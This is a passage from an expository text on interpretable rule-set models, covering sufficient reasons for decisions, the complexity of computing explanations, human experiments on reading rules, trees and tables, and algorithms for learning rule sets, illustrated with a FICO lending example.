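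Short contrastive explanations do not guarantee short sufficient reasons. Cooper and colleagues use parity as the counterexample, where changing any single condition reverses the decision but the only sufficient reason consists of all the conditions. Conversely, if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features, then any decision can be reversed by changing at most k features. This is because a case's decision flips when it is given the feature values in the sufficient reason for a case with the opposite decision.

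### Which class the rules should describe

People mostly ask why when a decision goes against them, and lenders may be legally required to give reasons. This is an argument for writing rules that describe refusals, because a rule that fires can serve as the reason, with no need to assemble one from several failed conditions. In the first section's rewrite of the FICO model as four refusal rules, "estimate ≤ 69" fires on C and uses only the estimate, while "accounts ≤ 22 AND estimate ≤ 75" fires on D and uses only those two facts.

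The approval rules are still the better guide to what an applicant could change. D needs only more accounts to meet rule 1, or only a better estimate to meet rule 2. With the refusal rules, D would have to find a change that avoids all four. Reaching 23 accounts, for example, gets D out of the rule that fired, but D must then check another rule, which refuses anyone with at least 23 accounts and a burden above 63%. In general, people can most easily find the reason for a decision in the rules for the outcome they got, and what to change in the rules for the outcome they wanted. A lender that can keep both sets short has good reason to publish both.

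Even a correct set of refusal rules may not list every reason for a refusal. There are nine ways to pick one failed condition from each of the two approval rules. One is contradictory (at most 22 accounts and at least 23), and several others are redundant because they contain a shorter combination, which leaves five. Four of these are the refusal rules from the first section. The fifth, "burden above 63% and estimate at most 75", is E's second reason. The first section's set leaves it out because the other four rules already cover everyone it applies to.

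### When the fired rule says too much

For a "yes", the fired rule is always sufficient, but it may contain conditions that made no difference. Take the rule set

(a AND b) OR (NOT a AND b).

The rule set (a AND b) OR (NOT a AND b) is equivalent to b. When a and b both hold, b alone is the sufficient reason for the decision, because the second rule would have fired if a had failed. But a reader who sees the first rule fire would naturally, and wrongly, conclude that a helped.

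The FICO rules have a milder form of the same problem. Applicant F, with 30 accounts, an estimate of 80 and a burden of 40%, satisfies Rule 1, whose first condition is "at least 23 accounts". But F would have been approved with any number of accounts, because an estimate of at least 76 and a burden of at most 63% always satisfy one of the two rules. F's sufficient reason is therefore {estimate, burden}. The number of accounts does matter for applicant A from the first section, who has 30 accounts, an estimate of 72 and a burden of 40%, because with 22 accounts an estimate of 72 would be too low. Rule 1 therefore gives an exact reason for A's approval but includes an unnecessary condition, the number of accounts, when used to explain F's.

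Editing rule 1 would not fix this, because dropping any of its conditions would make the model approve people it now refuses. The extra fact is unnecessary only for applicants like F, whose estimate also clears the higher threshold in rule 2.

### How hard it is to find a reason

With two rules and three columns, anyone can work out these explanations on paper. For larger rule sets, the difficulty depends on the task and on whether the decision was positive or negative. In the table, "hard" means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the model.

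| Task | For a "yes" | For a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a given set of facts is sufficient | hard (coNP-complete) | easy |
| Find a sufficient reason | hard | easy |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | hard | hard (hitting set) |
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | hard | easy |

A proposed reason for a "no" is valid if the facts it states make every rule fail. A reader can find such a reason by starting with all the facts of the case and deleting them one at a time, keeping a fact only if some rule would otherwise have no failed condition left. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is to satisfy the rule that fails on the fewest columns.

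The deletion method may not find the shortest reason for a "no". Suppose a case fails three rules. All three fail on condition a, and each also fails on one other condition, b, c or d respectively. Then {a} is a sufficient reason, and so is {b, c, d}. The deletion method could stop at either, because removing any condition from {b, c, d} would leave a rule that is no longer guaranteed to fail. Finding the smallest set of facts that includes a failed condition from every rule is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard.

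For a "yes", even checking a proposed reason is hard. The reason fails if there is even one case that agrees with it but for which no rule fires, so confirming it requires ruling out such counterexamples across all possible values of the other features. This problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP, the class of problems where a wrong answer has a short refutation but a right answer may have no short proof.

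Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, prove that finding a sufficient reason is hard by linking it to satisfiability, the problem of whether some combination of yes/no values meets every constraint in a list. In terms of rule sets, the proof starts with one rule for each constraint, which fires when the constraint is broken. It then adds a new condition, z, and a final rule that fires when every condition holds, including z. In the case where every condition holds, the final rule fires, so the decision is "yes". If the constraints have no solution, every possible case breaks one of them, so the model always predicts "yes" and the sufficient reason for this decision is the empty set. If there is a solution, no rule fires for those values when z is false, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason. A fast method for finding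 sufficient reasons could therefore be used to solve any satisfiability problem quickly.

Audemard and colleagues considered three explanation tasks and six verification tasks, such as testing whether a rise in income can turn an approval into a refusal. The same test would detect the FICO model's odd behaviour when an applicant gains a 23rd account. All nine tasks have efficient algorithms for decision trees, but none does for rule sets, random forests or neural networks unless P = NP.

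In that classification, a readable rule set ranks no better than a neural network. But the classification describes how effort grows with the size of a model, so a model with two rules gets the same label as one with two thousand. It also measures effort for trees against the size of the tree, and part of the tree's advantage comes from having every combination written out in advance. The previous section's ten rules of two conditions each need a tree with 2,047 leaves, so even an algorithm that is efficient on that tree has a far larger model to work through.

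*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of rule length, answer size and number of rules. Its "decision sets" have rules for one class plus a default, so they are rule sets in the one-class sense. Finding a sufficient reason stays coNP-hard even with a fixed limit on rule length. Searching only for small answers is not enough either. Trying every set of up to k features takes roughly n^k steps with n features, and the paper gives strong evidence that no method for finding the smallest change that reverses a decision can avoid that kind of growth. Having few rules does help, because the fast-growing part of the running time then depends only on the number of rules, and the number of features matters much less.

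A counterexample to a reason for a "yes" has to make every rule fail. One way to test the reason is therefore to choose one condition from each rule to fail, and check whether those failures are compatible with each other and with the stated facts. If no combination is compatible, the reason holds. For F, the proposed reason fixes the estimate and the burden, so rule 1 can fail only if the applicant has at most 22 accounts, and rule 2 only if the applicant has at least 23. No applicant can meet both requirements, so the reason holds. With m rules of k conditions each, there are at most k^m combinations to check. The FICO model has nine. Ten rules of five conditions have about 9.8 million, which is too many to check by hand, but a computer can do it quickly.

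Explaining a decision by a larger model usually requires a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be made true. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) designed a query language in which a user specifies the kind of explanation wanted. They prove that a fixed number of solver calls can answer any yes/no query in the language, and that a polynomial number can compute an optimal explanation, such as a shortest reason. Both guarantees require a fast way to check whether a set of facts forces a "yes" and whether it forces a "no". Both checks are fast for decision trees, but only the second is fast for rule sets, so the guarantees don't cover rule sets.

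### Models with short reasons for every decision

Cooper and colleagues ask which models have short reasons for their decisions, regardless of how hard those reasons are to find. They call a model interpretable, for a given k, if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features. For yes/no features, this holds exactly when the model and its complement (the same model with the answers swapped) can both be written as k-DNFs.

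To prove this, first assume that both k-DNFs exist. Every case then satisfies a "yes" rule or a "no" rule, and that rule's conditions are a sufficient set of at most k features. Conversely, if every decision has a reason of at most k features, each reason can serve as a rule. Joining the rules for "yes" with OR gives one k-DNF, and joining those for "no" gives the other.

Such a model also needs at most k^k rules for each class, however many columns the table has. This bound comes from listing every "yes" rule that has at most k conditions, none of which can be dropped, and doing the same for "no".

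1. Every "yes" rule must contradict every "no" rule, or some case would satisfy both. Take any one "no" rule. It has at most k conditions, and each "yes" rule contains the negation of at least one of them. So at least 1/k of the "yes" rules have a condition in common.
2. Keep only those rules, and take a "no" rule that the common condition does not contradict. By the same argument, at least 1/k of the remaining "yes" rules share a second condition.
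3. After k rounds, at least 1/k^k of the original rules share k conditions. No rule has more than k, so only one rule can contain them all. The original list therefore had at most k^k rules.

If the "no" rules run out early, the common conditions already guarantee a "yes". A minimal rule then can't add further conditions to them, so again only one rule is left.

For k = 2 the limit is four rules per class, and Cooper and colleagues show that the "yes" rules must have one of three shapes: (a AND b) OR (c AND d), the same with (b AND c) added, or the same with both (b AND c) and (d AND a) added. Some of the letters may stand for the same condition. A model that can justify every decision with two facts therefore uses at most four conditions. The limit can't be lowered, as the previous section's example of k separate rules of k conditions shows.ಒShort reasons for every decision keep a model's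 size bounded, but from k = 4 onwards the limit is at least 256 rules per class, which can't guarantee that anyone could read the whole model.

The "at least three of five symptoms" policy from the previous section is a model of this kind for k = 3, because any three present symptoms explain a "yes" and any three absent symptoms explain a "no". A decision tree for the same policy, however, needs a path of five tests.

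It is not obvious how to learn such models from data, so Cooper and colleagues define a narrower family, called nested k-DNFs, with a structure that an algorithm can build. Arrange conditions in a grid of k rows and k columns. Each rule takes some number of conditions from the left end of each row, possibly none, and at most k in total. For k = 2, a lender might use this grid:

| | First | Second |
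|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | owns a home | no missed payments |
| Row 2 | has a job | over two years in that job |

The allowed rules include "owns a home AND no missed payments", "owns a home AND has a job" and "has a job AND over two years in that job". A rule can't use a row's second condition without its first. This restriction keeps the reasons for a "no" short. Each fact in a minimal reason must block some rule that the other facts leave open. With more than k such facts, two would block their rules through conditions in the same row. The rule that goes further along that row would contain both conditions, so the other fact would already have blocked it.

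Every k-DNF with at most k rules is nested, and so is every function of only k conditions. The three-of-five majority is not.

In their experiments, Cooper and colleagues compared a simple learning method for nested k-DNFs with CART, the tree learner used in earlier comparisons, on 11 datasets. They limited the trees to depth k, so that both kinds of model had reasons of at most k conditions. They averaged test accuracy over ten runs on each of five splits of the data. Swapping the classes can turn a nested k-DNF into a model that is no longer nested, so they learned rules for each class separately. On COMPAS, with 6,167 cases about criminal reoffending and 25 yes/no features, the results were:

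| k | CART accuracy | Rules for one class | Rules for the other class | CART leaves | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5% | 64.0% | 65.7% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 66.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 15.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 67.3% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 29.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 67.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 51.4 | 6.4 |

The rule counts in the last column are for the first of the two classes, and Cooper and colleagues report a similar pattern for the other. At k = 3, fewer than three rules did about as well as a tree with eight leaves. Choosing the other class raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, so on this dataset the choice affected accuracy as well as explanations.

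At k = 3, the better of the two rule sets beat the tree on six of the 11 datasets, tied on two and lost on three. At k = 6, it won on five, tied on one and lost on five. This count favors the rule sets because it picks the better of two results after the test. Some losses at k = 6 were large. CART reached 99.0% on a dataset of banknotes against 90.0% for the better rule set, and 92.3% on tic-tac-toe against 79.4%. A nested k-DNF can use at most k² different conditions, or 36 at k = 6, while a tree of depth 6 can have 63 tests. The losses may be due as much to the learning method as to this limit. Cooper and colleagues describe the method as a simple heuristic whose accuracy varied between runs, and they expect improved heuristics to perform significantly better.

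### Whether readable rules still need computed explanations

A prediction may have a short reason that someone reading the rules can't see. In 2023 Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev argued that even so-called interpretable models need software to compute their explanations, since people would otherwise have to solve NP-hard problems by hand. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, which Marques-Silva wrote with Mohamed Siala and Jordi Planes, gives conditions under which a person could do without the software. It proves that the fired rule is itself a sufficient reason if no two rules that predict different classes can fire on the same case and no rule contains a redundant condition, meaning one that could be deleted without changing the model.

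A condition can be redundant in two ways. The other conditions in its rule may imply it, as when a rule requires both a salary and "age over 10" and only adults have salaries. Or other rules may cover the cases it excludes, as with `a` in `(a AND b) OR (NOT a AND b)`.

They then tested models from widely used software, and many failed. In decision sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could fire on the same case. For Boomer, a rule learner, the figure was 99%. Boomer allows these conflicts deliberately, because it adds up the votes of many rules to gain accuracy, but a reader still can't treat any one rule as the reason for a decision.

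Redundant conditions were mainly a problem for trees. The analysis finished within an hour for 175 classification trees from the scikit-learn library. All of them had at least one condition made redundant by other paths, and an average of 33% of their conditions were redundant in this way. The average was 10% among affected trees from a commercial package that searches for optimal trees. The analysis also finished for 115 Orange decision sets, and only 13 of them had such a condition.

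The finding about conflicts does not apply to one-class rule sets, which cannot have conflicts, and the study discarded every model with only one output before testing. One-class rule sets can still contain redundancy, but a developer can remove it once, before anyone uses the model. The checks are hard in theory but were usually fast in practice. The Orange models averaged 175 rules, and testing every condition in one of them took about 10 seconds on a laptop, excluding the 12 models that ran out of time.

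Cleaning up the rule set only partly answers the objection. The proof assumes conditions of the form "column = value". With thresholds, a rule can be free of redundancy and still include more than is needed to explain a particular case, as rule 1 does for applicant F. The proof also covers only decisions where a rule fired. When no rule fires and the answer defaults to "no", the reader must still assemble a reason from the failed conditions.

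How much this matters depends on the number of rules. For the FICO model, a loan officer can work out the reasons by hand. For the census income data, where the rule sets of Dash and colleagues had an average complexity of 88, the officer would want software to find short reasons. The officer could still check the software's output, whereas a post hoc explanation of a neural network often has to be taken on trust. The officer can check the reason for a "no" against each rule in turn. For a "yes", the rule that fired is always a valid explanation, even if a shorter one exists.

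## What experiments with readers show

To find out whether people read these models correctly, researchers have given them rules, lists, trees and tables and asked them questions.

Those questions test different skills. With the FICO model, a loan officer simulates the model by working out what it predicts for applicant B, and describes a class by saying in general who gets approved. Spotting an error could mean noticing that a 23rd satisfactory account can turn an approval into a refusal. Making a better decision means lending, with the model's help, to more people who repay and fewer who don't.

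People can predict a system's decisions without being able to state its rule. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants predicted an AI system's decisions with at least 80% accuracy, but only 12 of them could state its rule correctly. Nine stated a wrong rule and two saw no pattern. The data were unfamiliar time series and participants couldn't see the rule, so the gap is probably smaller when readers have the rule in writing.

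### Decision sets against decision lists

The strongest evidence for unordered rules comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford who already knew how AND, OR and if-then-else work. Each student saw either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list, which is produced by a statistical method that favours few, short rules. Both models were trained on about 150,000 patient records covering six diseases.

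Ten of the twelve questions were true/false. In each, the students read a few facts about an invented patient and judged whether those facts were sufficient, in the previous section's sense, to be certain of a disease. For example, respiratory illness and smoking are not enough to conclude lung cancer, because the rule also requires an age of at least 50. In the other two questions, the students had to describe in plain language the patients to whom the model assigns a given disease.

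| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true/false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true/false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Two people graded every description, and the analysis excluded the roughly 10% on which they disagreed. If half the students saw each model, only seven or eight descriptions of the list were correct, so the list's figures for time and words are based on very few descriptions. The gap in accuracy, however, is too large to be explained by the small sample.

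The students' mistakes help explain it. They tended to describe a disease as a collection of separate conditions whichever model they had seen, which is right for a decision set but wrong for a decision list, where the order of the rules matters. Some readers of the list described one disease by the absence of another. Readers of the decision set also made mistakes, such as giving only one of several rules or leaving out a condition.

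The two models differed in more than their ordering, because different algorithms had learned them. The decision set had 12 rules and covered all six diseases. The list had 11 rules, with none for two rare blood cancers. Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average rule length of 3.2 conditions for the set and 8.5 for the list, but the list's figure adds the conditions of all earlier rules to each rule. If the list's rules were about equally long, they had about 1.4 conditions each as printed, so the list was probably the shorter text. Its length therefore probably doesn't explain its poor results.

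The grading is a bigger worry. A correct description of the list had to include the negations that "else" implies. For the decision set, the grading guidelines required only the rules that belong to the disease, and left out the tie-breaking for patients who match rules for different diseases. Including it would have made the descriptions longer and harder to write.

This objection doesn't apply to one-class rule sets, which have no ties. The experiment is relevant to them only when they are compared with a list that mixes classes, because a list whose rules all predict "yes" is itself a rule set. The experiment didn't test a class without rules, such as the "no" class of a one-class rule set, because every disease in the decision set had at least one rule. It also provides little evidence about readers without training in logic, such as most loan applicants.

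*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a second comparison, which used credit card data and 70 undergraduates from a machine learning class. The students studied a model and then used it to predict two cases. They were most accurate with two kinds of rule set, one of them the paper's own, and least accurate with SBRL, a decision list. So the rule sets did better at simulation as well as description. But the models differed in size, which seems to have affected speed. Students took less than half as long with the paper's compact rule sets as with rules from RIPPER, and they were also faster with the decision list than with RIPPER's rules.

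### Trees, tables and rules

Neither of those experiments included a decision tree. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with decision tables, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several columns. The 51 participants, who were not experts, evaluated credit applications. They did significantly better on accuracy, speed and confidence with decision tables, which they also voted the easiest to use.

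Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, describe the rules in that experiment as lists. If so, the rules had the same handicap as the list that the Stanford students struggled with, and a short unordered rule set might have done better. Otherwise, the result seems to count against rule sets, especially because the subject was credit.

Other experiments favour other formats. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, cite two in which trees beat rule-based models, by Subramanian and colleagues (1992) and by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011). Both used experts, but the first measured only accuracy, and the second measured how understandable people found the models. Yuan and colleagues cite another in which if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when readers had to find the conditions that led to a particular action.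 A small experiment in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that people worked faster with a tree or a list than with a neural network and rated both higher, but that is an easy test for a readable model.

None of these experiments showed people the same function written as a rule set, as a list and as a tree, so readers' success with one format could be due to the function rather than the format.

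### The same logic in different forms

Booth and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of logical form alone. They wrote summaries of when a software agent takes some action in highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. For example, a driving agent might merge left when there is a vehicle in front of it and none to its left. Each summary began as an OR-of-ANDs. The researchers then translated it into equivalent forms, including an AND-of-ORs and a decision diagram, which tests one condition at a time, like a decision tree.

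Twenty-five participants recruited at MIT answered 60 questions each. They read a summary of an agent's behavior as an indented bullet list, looked at a situation and said whether the agent would act. Some agents were designed to behave badly so that participants couldn't answer from common sense.

The OR-of-ANDs form had no significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence, though the researchers had expected it to be the easiest. Participants got 92.6% of the answers right and took 32.5 seconds on average. The setting affected all three measures, and the size of the formula affected time and confidence.

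With 25 people and accuracy that high, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. It also controlled for formula size, so if a rule set is easier to read because it is shorter, that benefit counts as an effect of length rather than form. Such a benefit would fit the earlier comparison of trees and rules, where the shortest form depended on the function. In the pilot tests, participants were unwilling to work through two of the forms because they were so long. One of these was an OR-of-ANDs with a separate rule for every full combination of values.

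Accuracy also fell when a formula negated a whole group of conditions, as in "none of the following". The statistical evidence is thin, since the effect only just passed the usual significance threshold and the researchers ran 24 such tests. But 23 of the 25 participants said in interviews that "none of" was particularly hard. A refusal under the FICO approval rules has this form, which gives a lender another reason to write out the refusal rules.

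### What slows readers of a decision set

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six online experiments that tested only decision sets and varied their complexity. Each experiment had 150 recruits. The decision sets described either the food preferences of invented aliens or the drugs that would treat them, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what a decision set would recommend, verify a suggested recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference.

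The researchers varied the size of the model, the number of times the relevant facts appeared in it, and the number of "cognitive chunks". A chunk is an intermediate concept that stands for a combination of conditions. For example, a lender could define an "established borrower" as someone with at least 23 satisfactory accounts and a revolving burden of at most 63%.

Chunks had the largest effect, each adding about six seconds of reading time. An extra line in the model added only about one second. Repeating the same facts in more lines had no significant effect. Size had a significant effect in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table of results differ on which one. None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

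More surprisingly, readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule stated its conditions in full than when they had to look up the definition of a named chunk. For a lender, this suggests writing out "accounts ≥ 23 AND burden ≤ 63%" each time, even though this looks more repetitive.

Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about overlap between rules, which the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues penalises, and more about length and new concepts. But they lengthened lines by adding terms to the recommendation rather than the conditions, because readers could scan conditions quickly. So the experiments don't show how a fourth or fifth condition affects readers, although complexity scores for rule sets count every condition.

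Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. Participants took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to answer simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong. Rejected applicants are likely to ask this kind of question.

The final analysis included only 367 of the 900 recruits. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Excluding them makes sense if the intended readers are trained professionals, but their failure means that more than half of a fairly well-educated online sample couldn't reliably use a decision set after a short tutorial. A bank that prints its rules in a letter shouldn't assume its customers will do better.

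### Layout

Some of the difficulty comes from the way rules appear on the page. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 338 online participants and analysed data from 303 of them. Everyone saw the same 18 rules, which used eight features in total and at most three conditions each. The rules came from diabetes data, but people in a pilot had guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease.

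One group read the rules as ordinary text. The others saw them with each feature in its own column. In that layout, the four FICO refusal rules from the first section would look like this:

| Refuse if | Satisfactory accounts | External risk estimate | Revolving burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | | ≤ 69 | |
| Rule 2 | | | > 78% |
| Rule 3 | ≥ 23 | | > 63% |
| Rule 4 | ≤ 22 | ≤ 75 | |

Laying out the rules in columns cut the average time for a prediction question by 18 to 19 seconds, from just over 40. Accuracy was close to 100% with or without columns. For questions about what the high-risk rules had in common, columns saved about 7 seconds, and replacing the words with small graphics raised the saving to about 11 seconds. The change in layout saved far more time than a lender would gain by deleting a few rules, as Lage and colleagues' results suggest.

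The prediction questions differed slightly from simulation because they asked for the most common prediction among the rules that matched a partly described patient, so readers had to find and count several rules. In a one-class rule set, the reader can stop at the first rule that matches, so columns may save less time.

This finding may also explain part of the earlier success of decision tables. A table puts each feature in its own column, while rules usually appear as lines of text. Laying out rules in columns might close some of the gap, but Yuan and colleagues didn't include decision tables in their comparison.

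Laying out rules in columns doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive grid to read a list of 20 rules that approximated a neural network. They answered most questions correctly, but one had trouble seeing that a rule applies only when all its conditions hold.

### Rules against weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rule-based models with models that add up weighted factors, using 340 online participants. Another 300 people failed the comprehension check, a slightly smaller share than in the experiments of Lage and colleagues. The "rules" were decision trees of depth 2 or 3. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, seeing the explanation in some trials and relying on memory in others.

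| Accuracy in predicting the network | Tree in view | Tree from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Participants who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without them in view. On wine, they scored 72.3% from memory, against 63.9% for the tree group. On mushrooms, where the factors combined less additively, the tree group did better with the explanation in view, at 78.7% against 65.6%. People seem to learn roughly which factors matter, but exact thresholds are hard to remember, so an officer who uses a rule set should keep it in view.

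Rawshan and colleagues also asked participants to change one feature to reverse the network's decision. On the wine data, participants succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. That result probably exaggerates the weakness of rules. The tree only approximated the network, so crossing one of its thresholds often left the network's decision unchanged. The thresholds are exact when a rule set makes the decisions itself.

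### What people say they prefer

Preference is easier to measure than understanding, and it varies a lot between groups. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) simplified two equations, one for loan default and one for fraud, into more readable forms. One form was a directional rule, such as "predict default when total payment is low and time since last payment is high", with several more factors. Two others were point systems, a scorecard that gives each condition a different number of points and a tally that counts how many conditions hold.

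In one study, 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers chose which form they would use in practice. The finance group chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a points-based form in 29%. The AI researchers chose a points-based form in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Both groups rarely chose the equation. The 14 people in the finance group judged two models each, so their 57% represents about 16 choices, which is only weak evidence of what the profession prefers.

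The finance group's favourite form reads like a single AND rule, but it gives no cut-offs for "low" and "high", and the underlying model multiplies the actual values together. A reader can learn from it whether each factor raises or lowers the prediction but can't work out the prediction itself. None of the forms was an OR-of-ANDs rule set, which would have given exact cut-offs.

Respondents didn't know how accurate the forms were. On the loan data, the directional rule scored 0.64 on a measure of how well a model picks out defaulters, where random guessing would score about 0.10. The scorecard scored 0.33 and the tally 0.30, so the AI researchers mostly preferred forms that were much worse at picking out defaulters.

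When people do know the accuracy of both models, they disagree about how much of it to give up for a rule they can read. In an experiment reported in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), participants chose between a rule and an opaque model after seeing the estimated accuracy of each. Many switched to the opaque model when the rule was only a few percent less accurate, but at least 30% still wanted the rule when its accuracy was three quarters of the opaque model's. The paper concludes that the end user should choose the model, but in lending or bail, someone other than the user suffers from the model's mistakes.

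### Spotting errors and deciding better

Most of the evidence so far is about whether people can simulate a model, with some about whether they can describe it or tell how changing a fact would affect its output. Advocates of readable models often also hope that a person who understands a model will catch its mistakes and make better decisions with its help.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 3,800 participants used models that predicted house prices. The models behaved identically but used either few or many inputs, and only some participants could see their workings. As expected, people were best at predicting a small model's output when they could see its workings, but they were no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. People who could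 see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These models were not rule sets, and a model with only two rules may not overload readers. Noticing one bad house price is also a different task from reading a model to find a faulty rule. Still, the result undermines the assumption that someone who can simulate a model will also catch its errors.

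None of the experiments with rule sets or decision sets described here asked readers to find a fault in the rules, or measured whether decisions about loans, diagnoses or bail improved. Lage and colleagues leave error-finding and decisions about trust to future work. Fault-finding would not be hard to test. Researchers could show loan officers the FICO model as a rule set, a tree or a table, and count how many notice that one more good account can cause an applicant to be refused the loan.

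## How rule sets are learned from data

To learn the FICO model, an algorithm has to find its two rules among an enormous number of others. Each of d yes/no conditions is either in a rule or not, so there are 2^d − 1 possible non-empty rules. The FICO data of Lawless and colleagues have 347 conditions after binarisation, which gives about 3 × 10^104 possible rules. Many of these can never apply because they contain both a condition and its negation, but the rest are still too many to list. The algorithm must also choose which rules to combine, and n candidate rules can form 2^n different rule sets.

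Even if rules are kept short, the number of possible rule sets is very large. The FICO data allow about seven million rules of at most three conditions, which can be combined into about 24 trillion pairs and more than 10^19 sets of three. Practical methods therefore leave most of these combinations unexamined, and they differ mainly in which ones they leave out.

### One rule at a time

The older rule learners CN2 and RIPPER use covering, also called separate-and-conquer. They learn one rule, set aside the cases it covers, and repeat. This is fast because the algorithm never compares whole rule sets, but a good first rule can lead to a poor set.

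Suppose six borrowers repaid, and three rules each cover some of them and no defaulters. Rule P covers borrowers 1, 2 and 3, rule Q covers 4, 5 and 6, and rule R covers 2, 3, 5 and 6. An algorithm that always adds the rule that covers the most borrowers not yet covered starts with R. Only P covers borrower 1 and only Q covers borrower 4, so the algorithm has to add both. It ends with three rules, although P and Q would have been enough, because a plain covering algorithm never goes back to delete R.

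Lawless and colleagues object that covering methods rely on criteria only loosely tied to accuracy and don't explicitly account for complexity. In two comparisons, covering methods produced much more complex rule sets. On the FICO data, RIPPER's rule sets had an average complexity of 88.1, compared with 13.3 for Lawless and colleagues' method, though accuracy was practically the same. On the medical records that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, CN2 produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions, about three times as many rules as their own method, and the rules were about three times as long on average.

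### Mining candidates and selecting among them

A second family of methods first builds a list of candidate rules and then chooses a good subset. A mining algorithm builds the list by collecting every combination of conditions that holds for at least a chosen share of the rows. Lakkaraju and colleagues set that share at 1%.

Their method then scores each possible decision set on seven weighted terms. The score rises with fewer rules, fewer conditions, and less overlap, both between rules for the same class and between rules for different classes. It also rises when every class has a rule, when rules apply to fewer cases of the wrong class, and when more cases have at least one correct rule.

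This score is submodular, meaning that adding a rule to a set never raises the score by more than adding it to a subset of that set. A rule that is correct for 100 patients adds all 100 to an empty model, but only 40 if other rules already cover the other 60. Finding the highest-scoring set is NP-hard, but submodular scores allow approximations with a guarantee. Lakkaraju and colleagues use smooth local search, which estimates the effect of each candidate rule by adding it to and removing it from many random sets. It keeps candidates that clearly help, drops those that clearly hurt, and repeats until nothing changes. The better of two runs has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the maximum.

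The guarantee of at least 2/5 of the maximum score does not ensure accuracy. It requires a score that is never negative, so Lakkaraju and colleagues subtract each penalty from an upper bound on that penalty. For overlap, the bound is the number of rows times the square of the number of candidates. With 100,000 rows, 1,000 candidates and equal weights, a decision set with no rules scores 2 × 10^11 on the two overlap terms alone, while correctly covering every row would add only 100,000. The empty set therefore reaches more than 99.999% of the maximum and easily meets the guarantee. Other weights would change these figures, but the guarantee would still apply to the score and not to accuracy, so the method has to be judged on its experimental results.

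Bayesian rule sets, a method that Tong Wang, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2017, also selects from mined candidates, but for a single class. The method looks for the most probable rule set given the data and some prior assumptions about the set's shape. It searches by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse model to avoid getting stuck. When Lawless and colleagues ran the method with the recommended settings, the miner kept only rules that had at most three conditions and covered at least 5% of the rows. A filter then cut the list to 5,000. On the FICO data, the 5% threshold removes any rule that covers fewer than 494 applicants, so rules for smaller groups are lost before selection begins.

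Selection can also aim for coverage. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on 12 datasets. On average, the rules in interpretable decision sets fired on only 35% of test cases and RIPPER's rules on 31%, leaving the rest to the default prediction. Tuning probably explains part of the low coverage, because when Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned interpretable decision sets, they chose weights that left at most 15% of cases uncovered, and their medical model left 13%.

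The main algorithm of Antony and colleagues takes candidate rules from an ensemble of decision trees and keeps those that are short and accurate enough. It then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and discards candidates that overlap with it too much. Average coverage rose to 97%, and a faster variant reached 91%. The main algorithm is guaranteed to achieve a share of the best possible coverage, though that share can shrink as the candidates overlap more. The faster variant is guaranteed a quarter of the best value of a combined score, which adds a weighted reward for low overlap to the coverage. At every weight in their experiments, from 1 to 500, a single rule that covers one case already scores more than half of the maximum, so this guarantee ensures almost no coverage, and the measured 91% is much better evidence of how much the variant covers.

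High coverage is a sensible goal for a decision set, because a case that matches no rule gets a default prediction with no explanation. It would be a mistake for a rule set that describes only the positive class, since a perfect one matches no negative cases.

### The whole problem as an integer program

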